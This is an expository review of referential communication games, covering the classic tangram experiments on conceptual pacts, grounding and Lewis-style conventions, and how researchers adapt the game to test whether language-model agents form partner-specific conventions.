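# Referential communication games as a test of whether AI agents form shared conventions

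## The referential communication game and the ideas behind it

A referential communication game is an experiment in which two partners talk about things that have no established name. One partner, the director, describes a figure, and the other, the matcher, tries to pick it out of a set. The pair works through the same set repeatedly. Psychologists have used the game since the 1960s to study how people come to agree on words. More recently, AI researchers have had language models play one or both roles to see whether models do too.

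Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, designed the version of the game that much later work follows. Two students sat at tables with an opaque screen between them. Each had the same twelve cards, and each card showed a tangram, an abstract silhouette made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order, while the other, the matcher, had them in a random order. The two had to talk until the orders matched. They did this six times, with both sets in a new order each round.

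In the first round, one director called one of the figures "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". In the second, it became "the person ice skating that has two arms?", spoken as a question. The third description was much the same, but not spoken as a question. From the fourth round on, it was "the ice skater". The phrase got shorter, and "a" changed to "the", which speakers use when they assume the listener knows which one they mean. This example is simpler than most because the director needed only one turn per round, while other pairs went back and forth. But the shortening was typical, as directors averaged 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth.

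### The distant reader

The game goes back to two papers by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, from 1964 and 1966. Clark and Bangerter describe the papers in *Changing Ideas about Reference*. Participants described abstract line drawings, four at a time, so that a partner could put them in the same order. One participant first called a drawing "an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand", then shortened this over successive references to "the inverted martini glass", "the martini glass", and "the martini".

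This is hard to reconcile with an account of reference that was still standard in 1970, when David Olson stated it most plainly. On this account, to refer to a thing is to specify it relative to a set of alternatives. If the thing is a small circle and the alternatives include a large circle and a small square, "the circle" is too little and "the small circle" is just enough. But the martini drawing had the same alternatives every time, so singling it out should have taken as much description at the end as at the start.

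In the 1966 experiment, Krauss and Weinheimer varied whether speakers got feedback from a partner. Some participants talked to a partner who answered with things like "uh-huh" or "which one?". Others talked into a tape recorder, for a partner who would listen later. The average description fell from ten words to two when a partner answered, but did not shorten at all with the tape recorder. So repetition alone does not shorten descriptions, since the people using the tape recorder presumably had as much practice, and were as bored, as the others.

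Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs called the older view the literary model, because the speaker refers as though writing to a distant reader. She chooses a noun phrase that uniquely identifies the thing, and her reference is complete once she says it, whatever the listener does. Recorded conversations don't work this way. In an exchange that Clark and Bangerter discuss, Ann wants to mention a couple and isn't sure that her friend Betty knows them by name. She tries "the Fords?" and gets no answer, then "Mrs Holmes Ford?", then "the cellist?", at which Betty says "oh yes" and Ann goes on with her story. It would be odd to count these as three references rather than one that Ann made with Betty's help.

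The 1986 design allowed this because Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs paired two ordinary participants and let them say as much as they liked, whereas Krauss and Weinheimer had paired each participant with a confederate of the experimenter.

### Common ground and grounding

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, divide every contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, A utters something for B to consider. In the acceptance phase, B gives evidence of having understood it. The evidence can be an "okay", a nod, a next turn that makes sense as a reply, or just B's continued attention. Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence of this kind and don't settle for an absence of complaints. How much they need depends on the purpose, and for a card game a quick "got it" will usually do. Grounding is the whole process by which partners establish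 that they have understood each other, and it adds to their common ground.

Common ground is what partners know or believe together, with a condition on "together". It isn't enough that A knows something and B happens to know it too. Clark and Bangerter define it with a clause that refers to itself. A proposition *p* is common ground for A and B when:

(*i*) A and B have information that *p* and that *i*.

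Because the information includes *i* itself, each of them also has the information that the other has it, and so on, without having to work through an infinite list.

Some common ground is communal. Two strangers who discover that they both work at the University of Illinois can talk about "the stadium" straight away. The rest is personal, and comes from what two people have said and seen together. "The ice skater" draws on both. Any English speaker knows what an ice skater is, but only this pair has agreed that the phrase refers to that card, so a newcomer who joined in the sixth round might well pick the wrong one.

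Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that descriptions get shorter because partners minimise their joint effort, meaning the work that both of them do between the first attempt at a reference and its acceptance. In the first round, it often takes less effort to offer a rough description and let the matcher query it than to plan a perfect one. Once the matcher has accepted a description, the director can rely on that acceptance and use a shorter one.

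### Pacts and conventions

Partners in these games come to reuse the same words for the same thing, which researchers call lexical entrainment. It also occurs outside tangram games. Garrod and Anderson (1987), in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, had pairs of students guide each other through a computer maze. They found that one pair might use "row" for vertical lines of boxes while another used it for horizontal ones, but that each pair was consistent within a stretch of dialogue.

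Researchers can count entrainment in a transcript. A conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two partners on how to see a thing and what to call it, is a possible explanation of the count. Some people called one tangram "the ice skater" and others called it "the ballerina", and the shape fits both names. Directors tend to hedge when they propose a description ("looks like", "kind of") and drop the hedge once the matcher has accepted it. Clark and Bangerter point out that a director who then switched to "the ballerina" would be hinting that something was wrong with "the ice skater". They also mention a pair who never agreed on how to see a figure. The director ended up calling it "your monk and my machine gun", and the matcher presumably still placed the card correctly. Because partners can succeed at the game without seeing the figure the same way, a high score is weak evidence of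 a pact.

The standard analysis of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains, Lewis started from coordination problems, where people gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. In one example, two friends want to have dinner together and don't mind which of two restaurants they go to. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same place and 0 if they don't. In another, a phone call drops and both callers want to resume it. If both ring back, they get a busy signal, and if both wait, nothing happens, so each gets 0 in either case. If one rings and the other waits, the caller gets 1 because they pay for the call, and the other person gets 2.

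When such a problem keeps coming back, a solution that worked before becomes the obvious one to try again. In some places with bad telephone lines, according to Garrod and Anderson, whoever placed the call is the one who rings back. Lewis's definition, from 1969, makes this exact. Take a population *P* and a situation *S* that recurs in it. A regularity *R* in how members of *P* act in *S* is a convention if the following are true, and are common knowledge in *P*:

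1. all the members follow *R*;
2. each member counts on the others to follow it;
3. the members rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
4. everyone prefers general conformity to *R*, provided that all but at most one person conform;
5. everyone would likewise prefer general conformity to some other regularity *R′*, on the same proviso, where nobody could follow *R* and *R′* at once.

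The fourth clause keeps a convention going, since nobody gains by breaking it alone. The fifth makes the convention arbitrary, meaning that an alternative would also have worked. English speakers call a certain animal a dog because other English speakers do, but they could have used another word.

Philosophers have disputed nearly every part of this definition, and two of their objections matter for machines. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that their words are still conventional, so the arbitrariness must lie in the situation and in how the practice arose, whether or not the participants know about it. This version is much easier to apply to a language model, because no one has to decide what the model believes about alternatives. Other critics, including Cailin O'Connor, treat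 arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends on how likely a given solution was to emerge, so a name that nearly every speaker would have chosen is hardly conventional.

A pact between two people has much of this structure. They repeatedly have to identify a card, they have a precedent for what to call it, and other names would have worked. However, Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, point out that conventions extend to complete strangers, so a customer can order an espresso in any café in the United States and expect roughly the same drink. A pact is partner-specific because it depends on what the two people have said to each other, and directors who get a new matcher tend to go back to longer descriptions.

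The literature uses these terms more loosely. Hawkins and colleagues use "ad hoc convention" interchangeably with "conceptual pact", and Garrod and Anderson wrote of "local and transient conventions". AI papers often say only "convention", as in the title of *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), a study of a communication game between partners. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reserves "convention" for durable, community-wide pairings of words with meanings. That seems better, because even a clean result about two agents in one session doesn't show whether a third agent would pick up the word.

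### What a language model brings to the game

The game needs little change for AI players, at least on the surface. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) describes an experiment modelled closely on the 1986 one, with every combination of human and AI in the two roles. The AI partner in such studies is usually a vision-language model, a language model that takes images as well as text.

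Its memory is another matter. A model produces each reply from its weights, the numbers that training fixed, and from its context window, the text and images that it receives as input. Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, write the arrangement down as a formula. Each exchange about one target is a tuple (*C*, *c*, *s*, *l*, *f*), made up of the images on show, the target among them, the director's words, the matcher's choice and the feedback on that choice. When exchange *t* comes round, a model in the matcher's seat receives

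*F*(*I*, *R*[:*t*], *C*ₜ, *s*ₜ),

where *I* is the instructions, *R*[:*t*] is the record of all the earlier exchanges, and *F* is the procedure that selects and lays out the material. Only the record grows. The weights stay as they were, and whatever the model does differently in the sixth round it does because the record is longer. Hua and Artzi call this in-context adaptation, and contrast it with earlier work that changed a network's weights during the game, which would be expensive with a large model.

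A student still has some memory of the first round's cards after they are out of sight, but a model has no perceptual record apart from what is in its prompt, as Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) stress in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*. Anything a person could recall from an earlier round therefore has to be in the prompt. If experimenters leave out the old pictures, the model has the words "the ice skater" but no figure to attach them to. Because everything that distinguishes this partner from any other is in the prompt, experimenters can also copy that record, cut it, or replace it with someone else's, which they could never do with a student's memory.

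Hua and Artzi had reason to expect models to do well. The models' training text is full of people shortening what they say to each other, and their input includes the history of the game. But a model could get perfect scores by writing a full description of the target every time, as if for a reader who had seen nothing before. This strategy would match the literary model of reference almost exactly.

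These studies use "round" and "trial" to mean different things. In the ice-skater example, a round is one pass through the whole set of cards, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs called a trial. Hua and Artzi call that pass a repetition and use "trial" for a single exchange about one target, which Wang and colleagues call a round. "Round 5" can therefore mean the fifth pass through the set or the fifth exchange.

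When both partners are machines, they are often two copies of one model. Zeng and colleagues warn that such a pair may settle on an expression more readily than two different models or two people would. Lewis's examples show why. Two players who reason in exactly the same way from the same information will always meet in the restaurant problem, even with no precedent or agreement, but will always fail in the telephone problem, because both will ring or both will wait. Naming a figure is much more like choosing a restaurant. Two copies of a model don't behave exactly alike in the game, since their output usually involves some randomness and only the director sees which figure is the target. Still, if one copy is inclined to see a skater, the other probably is too, so they may never run into the trouble over the monk and the machine gun.

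This shared inclination may not count as communal common ground. Common ground requires each partner to believe the other has the information, and two copies of a model can produce the same phrase without either one representing anything about its partner.

When two models end up using the same words, they may have agreed on them during the game, or they may have been going to use them anyway. Wang and colleagues call the first explanation partner-specific grounding and the second a shared task vocabulary learned in training. They object that earlier studies had no control that removed the pair's history while keeping the task, the model and the turn structure the same. Without such a control, a count of shared words can't distinguish between the two explanations, because any two speakers who describe the same figures will use some of the same words. For example, two students who had never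 met might both mention the arms when describing the skater.

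## What human pairs do in the game

In their 1986 experiment, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs recorded eight pairs of Stanford undergraduates, who drew lots for the two roles and finished all six rounds in about 25 minutes. The experimenters chose the twelve tangrams from a book of 4,000 so that they varied in how abstract they were and how much they looked alike. The director had to go through the positions in order, and after each round the experimenters told the partners about any cards that didn't match.

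The error rate was only 2%, so accuracy had almost no room to improve, but the amount of talk fell. Directors went from 41 words per figure to 8, and from 3.7 turns per figure to about one. The word count fell most between the first round and the second. The hardest figure averaged 26.5 words per round and the easiest 9.7, so it is risky to compare raw word counts from studies that use different figures.

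Descriptions often shortened less steadily than in the ice-skater series. Another director began with "sort of like an angel flying away or something" and mentioned the figure's two arms. In the second round this became "the angel flying away", and in the third just the "flying one". The director then returned to the angel with a longer description, "the one that looks like an angel", before shortening it to "the angel one" and finally "the angel".

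### Reaching acceptance

In the account that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs give, partners arrive at a reference by going through a cycle, as many times as they need to:

1. One partner, usually the director, presents a noun phrase, *x*.
2. The other partner accepts it, rejects it, or puts off a verdict, for instance with a hesitant "okay".
3. If *x* hasn't passed, one of them changes it. A repair corrects it to *x′*, an expansion adds something to make *x* + *y*, and a replacement swaps it for a different description, *z*.
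4. The new version goes back to step 2.

In most repairs, directors corrected their own mistakes, such as saying that a figure's legs were on the left when they were on the right. Expansions often involved both partners. One director called a figure "the rabbit", and the matcher answered with a drawn-out "uh". The director added that it was asleep, with ears and a head pointing down, and the matcher said "okay". Matchers could also add details themselves. When a director described a guy holding his book to the left, the matcher asked "kind of standing up?", and the director confirmed it.

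Replacements were rarer, at 10% of placements in the first round and almost none after the second. In one, the director described a figure as a person carrying something that looked like an upside-down hat, and the matcher offered "the guy that's pointing to the left again?" The director agreed, laughing, and used the matcher's description in the next round, so the name for a figure doesn't always come from the director.

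Directors sometimes added to a description after the matcher had accepted it. One director first described a figure as a person standing on one leg with a tail, and the matcher accepted this. The director, apparently not satisfied, added "looks like an ice skater", got a second "okay", and called the figure an ice skater in every later round. Directors made such additions in 35% of placements in the first round and 5% in the sixth.

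The rest of the negotiation declined at about the same rate. In the first round, matchers asked for more description in 36% of placements and offered an addition for the director to confirm in 37%. By the sixth round, these figures had fallen to 3% and 2%.

The director's opening phrase could itself invite help. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs sort these openings into six types:

- **elementary**: a single smooth phrase, such as "the guy leaning against the tree";
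- **episodic**: a phrase that comes in two or more bursts, such as "the goofy guy that's falling over, with his leg kicked up";
- **installment**: a phrase in parts, where the director waits for an "okay" after each part;
- **provisional**: a phrase that the director can tell is inadequate and immediately adds to, as when "the one that doesn't look like anything" led straight into a comparison with a tree;
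- **dummy**: a placeholder such as "the whatchamacallit";
- **proxy**: a phrase that the matcher supplies, as when a director got stuck on number 12 and the matcher said "chair".

The speaker can end any of these phrases in a rising tone to ask whether the matcher accepts it. The transcripts contained no dummy phrases and only five clear proxies. Elementary phrases rose from 52% of openings in the second round to 72% in the sixth, while episodic and provisional phrases together fell from 28% to 11%.

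Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call an exchange basic when the opening phrase works at once. The director says which figure goes in which position, the matcher says "okay" or "got it", and they move on to the next card. Basic exchanges made up 18% of placements in the first round and 55%, 75%, 80%, 88% and 84% in the next five.

The word count, which fell from 41 to 8, covers everything the director said about a figure, including answers to the matcher's questions. Much of the fall therefore came from pairs no longer needing to discuss the figure, and only part of it came from shorter names. In a version of the game that allows one message per figure, the count can fall only through shorter names.

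### Whose effort

Under Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's principle of least collaborative effort, partners minimise their joint effort, whereas in older theories speakers minimised only their own. A consequence, described in a review of 23 experiments by Bovet, Knutsen and Fossard (2023), *Direct and indirect linguistic measures of common ground in dialogue studies*, is that a speaker will sometimes do extra work to spare the listener. "Our favorite restaurant" is quick to say, but if the listener doesn't know which restaurant that is, a longer description takes the pair less effort overall.

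A speaker may also knowingly offer a phrase that isn't good enough. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs give three reasons for this: the speaker may not have time to plan a better phrase, the full description may be too much for the listener to take in at once, or the speaker may not know what the listener will accept. Directors used provisional phrases and installments, mainly in the early rounds. A speaker who only wanted to save their own effort, and who had to identify the figure with one noun phrase, would have no reason to use either.

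The matchers' questions fit the same principle. Matchers who didn't understand a description tended to say where the problem was, even though "what?" would have taken less effort. One matcher answered "person putting a shoe on" with "putting a shoe on?", and the director then explained which way the person faced and that he seemed to be sitting. The longer question presumably saved the pair some guesswork.

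In the first round, directors always described each figure, and they waited until the second round to refer to it as something both partners already knew. They could in theory have skipped this step and opened with "the one that looks like an ice skater", because both partners knew that they had the same cards. In a pilot study with pictures of six common animals, many directors did say "the zebra" or "the bear" straight away, because people already agree on how to see these animals.

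The most direct comparison between the two theories comes from how much descriptions shortened within a round. They got shorter by 4.6 words per position in the first round, by 1.0 in the second, and by only 0.4 in the sixth. If speakers only needed to rule out the alternatives, descriptions should have shortened as much in the sixth round as in the first. In every round, fewer cards are left as the matcher places them, and the twelfth needs hardly any description. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's explanation is that once a pair has agreed on "the ice skater", the director uses that name however many cards remain.

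Some of this flattening would happen anyway, because an eight-word description can't lose 4.6 words eleven times. But the decline also got smaller in proportion to the length of the descriptions, so having fewer words to cut doesn't fully explain the flattening. A straight line with the reported slope and average falls from about 66 words to 16 in the first round, a drop of roughly three quarters. In the sixth round, it falls from about 10 words to 6, a drop of less than half.

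A harder problem is that people in the first round are also learning how to play. Knutsen, Bangerter and Mayor studied 22 pairs in *Procedural Coordination in the Matching Task* and point out that partners coordinate on how to do the task, such as how to go about placing the cards, as well as on what to call things. This may account for some of the steep decline in words in the first round and some of the overall decline.

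Repetition alone is a weaker alternative explanation for why pairs' descriptions get shorter. Krauss and Weinheimer's tape-recorder experiment already counted against it, and Hupet and Chantraine (1992), in *Changes in Repeated References*, tested it more thoroughly. Their speakers described the same figures repeatedly with no partner present. Some were told before each round that a new person would later hear the description, and they used more and more words. The others were told that the same person would hear every round. Their word counts stayed level, and they used slightly more definite references. Neither group settled on names for the figures.

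Speakers in the second group had every reason to think that their listener had heard the earlier descriptions, so they could have started to shorten them to save words. But they had no sign that the listener had understood.

### Analogies and geometry

People can describe a tangram by saying what it resembles, such as a person meditating, or by listing its parts, such as a hexagon with a diamond at the bottom right. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call these analogical and literal perspectives, and people strongly preferred the analogies.

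In the first round, directors often gave both an analogy and a geometric description. One said that a figure looked like a burning candle, then described the diamond at the top, the long column below it and the piece sticking out to the left. These mixed descriptions made up 42% of the total. When directors used an analogy in the first round, it came first or alone 93% of the time, and the geometry followed as a way to check that the matcher had the right card. By the sixth round, 77% of definite references used an analogy alone, and 19% included any geometry. Only 17 of the 576 placements in the experiment had no analogy.

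Directors gave up literal descriptions such as "diamond" and kept analogies such as "candle". This is slightly surprising at first, because the matcher is more likely to recognize a diamond than to see a candle. Directors also seem to have been less sure of their analogies, as they hedged 42% of them with phrases like "sort of" but only 4% of their literal descriptions.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's explanation is that an analogy covers the whole figure at once. Someone who accepts that a figure is a person meditating can work out which part is the head and where the legs must be, but accepting that it contains a hexagon and a diamond doesn't give them a view of the whole. A single concept is also easier to agree on than several, so "ballerina" is better than "person with a leg sticking out back". Pairs often shortened a description by finding such a concept or by keeping one distinctive part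 of the picture, as when "the guy in a sleeping bag" became "sleeping bag".

People rarely referred to the history of the game itself, with descriptions like "the one we got confused on last time". Such descriptions were used alone in 2% of references and alongside others in another 7%. The remaining 90% relied only on features such as shape and appearance, which, unlike a card's position, stay the same from one round to the next.

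### The same game in a chat box

Eight pairs of students in one laboratory is a small sample, and language models usually communicate in text rather than speech. In *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019) ran the game online with the same twelve tangrams. They recruited 480 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each pair communicated through a chat box, and both partners could send as many messages as they liked.

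One version stayed close to the 1986 procedure, with matchers dragging figures into order. The transcripts were hard to analyse because partners could jump between figures or mention several in one message. In the second version, the computer highlighted one target at a time for the director, and the matcher clicked on a figure. After every click, the director saw which figure the matcher had chosen, and the matcher saw the right answer. Pairs played six rounds of twelve targets, with the figures rearranged each time. The main analysis uses 83 pairs from this version. It leaves out, among others, eight pairs who did so badly in most rounds that they seemed to be guessing or rushing.

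People made many more mistakes in the online games than in the laboratory. *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game* (Zhao and Conwell, 2025) reports that human accuracy rose from 78% in the first round to 96% in the sixth. *TRACE* (2026), a study of machine matchers, identifies the data as the same collection of games. The format probably explains part of the gap. Matchers who sort cards can work by elimination and move a card if a later description suits it better. Online, every click was a final choice among all twelve figures. Typed games can therefore show an improvement in accuracy that the 1986 experiment could not, because accuracy there was already close to its maximum.

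Descriptions again became much shorter, although they started out shorter than in speech. The larger sample let Hawkins and colleagues examine which words directors dropped. Between the first round and the last, directors dropped 94% of their pronouns, 93% of conjunctions and 91% of determiners such as "the" and "a", but only 59% of nouns. They tended to drop these small words along with whole phrases, rather than just switching to telegraphic English. The researchers tested this with a parser, a program that links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. Words that disappeared from one round to the next were 2.77 links apart on average, compared with 2.90 to 2.99 when the researchers deleted the same number of words at random, and more when they deleted function words first. The difference isn't large, but it was reliable.

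Words that the director used for only one figure in the first round were more likely to last than words used for several. The most distinctive word in a first description had a 24% to 31% chance of still being there in the sixth round, compared with 2.5% to 6.6% for a word picked at random. In the final descriptions, 57% of the words had been there from the start. Some of the others were near-synonyms of earlier words, such as "leg" for "foot", and some were later inventions, such as "portrait", which one pair didn't come up with until the third round.

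### Different pairs, different names

Hawkins and colleagues also measured how similar the descriptions were in meaning. As the game went on, a pair's successive descriptions of a figure became more alike, while different pairs' descriptions of the same figure grew further apart. Different pairs' first descriptions overlapped because they tended to mention several things. One director first described one figure as a person raising their arms like a choir singer and ended with "choir singer", while other pairs ended up calling the same figure a ghost or an angel.

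These two trends correspond roughly to the requirements in Lewis's definition. The names are stable, since a pair sticks to what works, and arbitrary, since other pairs do equally well with other names. Part of the second trend could be an artifact of a crude measure, because averaging over more words makes any two descriptions look more alike. To check this, the researchers shuffled each director's words among the twelve figures, which keeps the lengths but destroys the content. Real descriptions were more similar between pairs than the shuffled ones in every round, though the margin was narrow in the first round (0.774 against at most 0.764, on a scale where 1 means identical). A separate analysis that counted words without measuring their meaning also found that pairs were consistent with themselves and different from each other.

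It is less clear why pairs diverge. Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possibilities. Each director may have a favourite short name from the start, and give a long description first only because the matcher might not understand the short name. Or directors may be unsure what to call the figure, try a name more or less at random, and keep it if it works. The data rule out a strong preference that everyone shares, but they don't show which of these two explanations is right.

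The choice between them affects what we can infer from a name. If directors start with private favourites, a pair could end up with an unusual name that the director would have used with anybody. Differences between pairs are therefore not enough to show that a name is specific to the pair, so Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) and others tested directors with new partners.

### Matchers who say little

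The online matchers sent few messages. In the first round, 75% of them sent at least one over the twelve targets, and by the last round only 4% did. About half of their messages contained a question mark. Replying didn't clearly reduce errors. Matchers made errors on 20% of first-round targets when they wrote something and 23% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison isn't a fair test, however, since matchers may have written mainly when a description was hard to follow.

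Hardly anyone said "okay", so directors seem to have relied on the clicks to learn when they could shorten their descriptions. After a correct choice, a director's next description of that figure shrank more than it did after an error. The effect was specific to that figure. If success had simply made directors relax, they might also have shortened their description of whichever figure came next.

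This also explains the apparent conflict with Hupet and Chantraine, whose speakers had silent listeners and never settled on names. Those speakers got no evidence that they were understood, whereas a director who sees the matcher click on the right figure has fairly good evidence, even if the matcher types nothing. Boyce, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) found something similar on a larger scale in *Interaction structure constrains the emergence of conventions in group communication*. They varied how much feedback matchers could give across 313 online games, and descriptions still became more efficient and choices more accurate.

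Typing does change the conversation. In a 1985 study by Philip Cohen, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs discuss, one person told another how to assemble a water pump, by telephone or by keyboard. Both groups checked that they had understood each other, but people on the telephone were more likely to ask their partner to identify a part before they went on. In a chat box, the listener also can't interrupt halfway through a message. Hawkins and colleagues argue that the online directors must therefore have planned their shorter descriptions, since they typed each whole message before sending it. A speaker on the telephone could produce shorter and shorter descriptions just by talking until the listener cuts in.

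The fall in words and turns is one of the best-established results in this field. In the experiments that Bovet and colleagues reviewed, healthy people of around 70 showed it too, though they generally needed more words and turns at the start. In one of the reviewed studies, people in a laboratory guided a partner by phone to art installations in downtown Santa Cruz, and they gave fewer descriptions of each installation the second time.

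But shorter descriptions don't always come with the other signs of common ground. In several of the reviewed studies, people with amnesia or related memory problems cut their word counts about as much as healthy people did, but their use of "the" in place of "a" increased less. Other studies found that such patients differed from healthy people on both measures. Though mixed, this evidence is a good reason to look at more than length when judging whether a pair, human or not, has formed a pact. The table gives the main human results, with the 1986 figures from speech and the others from typed chat.

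| Measure | First round | Sixth round | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 | Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | about 1 | Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs |
| Placements made in a basic exchange | 18% | 84% | Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs |
| Placements where the matcher asks for more description | 36% | 3% | Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs |
| Definite references that use analogy alone | no definite references yet | 77% | Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs |
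| Correct choices | 78% | 96% | Zhao and Conwell |
| Matchers who send any message | 75% | 4% | Hawkins and colleagues |
| Similarity between one pair's successive descriptions | lower | higher | Hawkins and colleagues |
| Similarity between different pairs' descriptions | higher | lower | Hawkins and colleagues |

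## How researchers showed that a name belongs to a pair

Psychologists tested whether a pair had agreed on a name or whether the director would use it with anyone. They waited until the names stayed the same from round to round, then changed the objects on the table, brought in a new partner, or had a speaker suddenly use a different name.

### Names that outlive their purpose

Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark introduced the idea of a conceptual pact in *Conceptual pacts and lexical choice in conversation* (1996), which reports three experiments. Kronmüller and Barr (2015), in *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension*, summarise one of the main findings. People overwhelmingly call a car "the car", although "the vehicle" and "the sportscar" may be just as accurate. If a station wagon is also visible, "the car" is ambiguous, so a speaker will say "the sportscar". Once the station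 wagon is gone, "the car" is unambiguous again, but speakers tended to keep saying "the sportscar". *The positive side of a negative reference* gives a similar example, in which speakers who had called a couch "the old couch" kept calling it that when it was the only couch left.

This would be hard to show with tangrams, because they have no everyday names, so it is unclear when a director is being more specific than she needs to be.

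In Brennan and Clark's terms, an account like Olson's is ahistorical because it covers only the present scene. They argued for a historical account, in which past references also affect the choice of name. Recency matters because speakers are likely to reuse the name they used last. Frequency matters because a pair should find it harder to give up a name it has used many times than one it has used once. Names are also provisional, since the partner may not accept them and the pair can later simplify or abandon them. Finally, names are partner-specific.

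Nadig, Seth and Sasson (2015) report in *Global Similarities and Multifaceted Differences in the Production of Partner-Specific Referential Pacts* that directors were less likely to keep an agreed name with a new partner who hadn't helped settle on it. If directors reused names purely out of habit, because they had said them recently or often, it shouldn't matter who was listening. Habit could still have some effect, since someone who has said "the sportscar" five times might say it a sixth time to a stranger.

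### Replacing the matcher

A new partner differs from the old one in several ways at once. He hasn't heard the names, hasn't seen which figures they go with, and hasn't taken part in the conversation. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, separated these differences with groups of three students. The director first played six rounds with matcher A, using the same twelve tangrams in each round. She then played six more with matcher B. What varied was where B spent the first half of the experiment:

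- As a side participant, B sat silently about a metre from the director and could see her figures.
- As an omniscient bystander, B watched the figures and listened over a video link from the next room, and the director knew this.
- As a simple bystander, B sat two metres behind the director and heard everything, but couldn't see the figures.
- As a naive partner, B was in another room doing an unrelated task.

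Each condition had eight groups. The important comparison is between the director's last round with A and her first with B. In the table, an opening phrase is definite if it began with "the" or something similar, or had no article, like "stair climber".

| B's earlier role | Words per figure, last round with A | Words per figure, first round with B | Definite openings, last round with A | Definite openings, first round with B | Seconds for first round with B |
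|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side participant | 8.8 | 15.4 | 81% | 86% | 70 |
| Omniscient bystander | 11.3 | 22.6 | 89% | 50% | 128 |
| Simple bystander | 9.8 | 45.5 | 93% | 18% | 217 |
| Naive partner | 8.2 | 30.4 | 83% | 10% | 196 |

With a naive partner, directors nearly started again. A few minutes earlier they had said "the" or used a bare name for most figures, but now they did so for one in ten. Practice helped somewhat in the first round, when they used 30 words per figure with B, compared with 41 with A. That advantage almost disappeared in the second round, when they averaged 18 words with B and 19 with A, and the later rounds were similarly close. So a director's own familiarity with the figures explains rather little of the shortening.

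Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark found no director in the transcripts who took the obvious shortcut of saying "let's call this one stair climber from now on" after B had found a figure once.

The study measured the length and form of the references, but not whether the director ended up with the same name for a figure with both partners. She may well have led B to "stair climber" too. A name can therefore belong to a pair in two senses. Either other pairs don't use it, or only these two people can use it without first explaining it. The 1992 results are evidence for the second sense, in which even an ordinary name could belong to a pair.

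Directors used only definite references for the first figure when speaking to side participants, who had not yet done anything to show that they had been paying attention. The share of definite references was somewhat lower by the end of the round, so directors weren't gaining confidence as the side participants proved themselves.

Hearing the names without seeing the figures apparently did not help. Directors used reliably more words with simple bystanders than with naive partners. Perhaps these matchers tried to match each remembered phrase to a card, which took extra talk. With only eight groups per condition, a few talkative pairs could also explain the difference.

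The most important comparison for the theory is between side participants and omniscient bystanders, who had seen and heard the same things. Rounds with the bystanders took nearly twice as long as rounds with side participants and began with far fewer definite references. Directors should have treated the two groups alike if common ground were only shared information. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark explain the difference by proposing that people in a conversation share responsibility for understanding it. When a side participant lets the director carry on, the director can take this as a sign that the side participant has understood, but he can't infer the same from the silence of someone behind a camera.

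I put a little less weight on this comparison than on the others. The omniscient bystanders were Wesleyan students, while the other three conditions used Stanford students, although the groups performed alike with matcher A. The difference in word counts also fell just short of significance, and it might reflect directors' doubts that someone in the next room was watching closely rather than the bystander's status in the conversation.

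### Hearing every word

Michael Schober and Herbert Clark had already studied the same issue from the listener's side in *Understanding by addressees and overhearers* (1989). One person told another how to arrange twelve complex figures, while a third listened and tried to do the same. All three began as strangers with the same background information. The addressees placed the figures more accurately than the overhearers, even though the overhearers heard every word.

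Overhearers did worse than addressees, so a settled description was not good enough for every English speaker who had followed the game. Overhearers were at a disadvantage because they couldn't ask "which one?" or ask the director to wait. A director moves on when her addressee has understood, even though an overhearer may still be looking at the wrong card. In later rounds, he then hears short names for figures he never identified.

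*Understanding by addressees and overhearers* is about comprehension. *Priming and Conceptual Pacts in Overhearers' Adoption of Referring Expressions* tests whether people who hear a name go on to use it themselves. Participants took up the names if they were highly involved in the task, but mere exposure had very little effect. This counts against the idea that hearing a word is enough to make people repeat it. But common ground also made relatively little difference to which names they chose.

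### When a partner drops the name

If two people have an agreement, one of them should be surprised when the other breaks it. Metzing and Brennan (2003), in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, tested this by recording where listeners looked. Each listener worked with a confederate who called an object by the same name several times, such as "the shiny cylinder". Then either the same confederate or a second one asked for the object by the old name or a new one, such as "the silver pipe". The two confederates entered and left the room in turn, so the listener had no reason to think either knew what the other had said.

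When the speaker used the old name, listeners found the object equally quickly whoever was speaking. But when the speaker used a new name, listeners took about 286 milliseconds longer if the speaker was their original partner than if it was a new one. They looked at more of the other objects first, presumably because a partner who stops saying "the shiny cylinder" seems to mean something else. Listeners had no noticeable difficulty when a new partner called the same object "the silver pipe".

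The experiment was small, with 24 listeners and eight test objects spread over four conditions. The live confederates also knew when they were breaking their own agreement. Kronmüller and Barr point out that this is uncooperative, and that a speaker who knows she is doing it may sound hesitant or odd. Recordings avoid this problem but create another.

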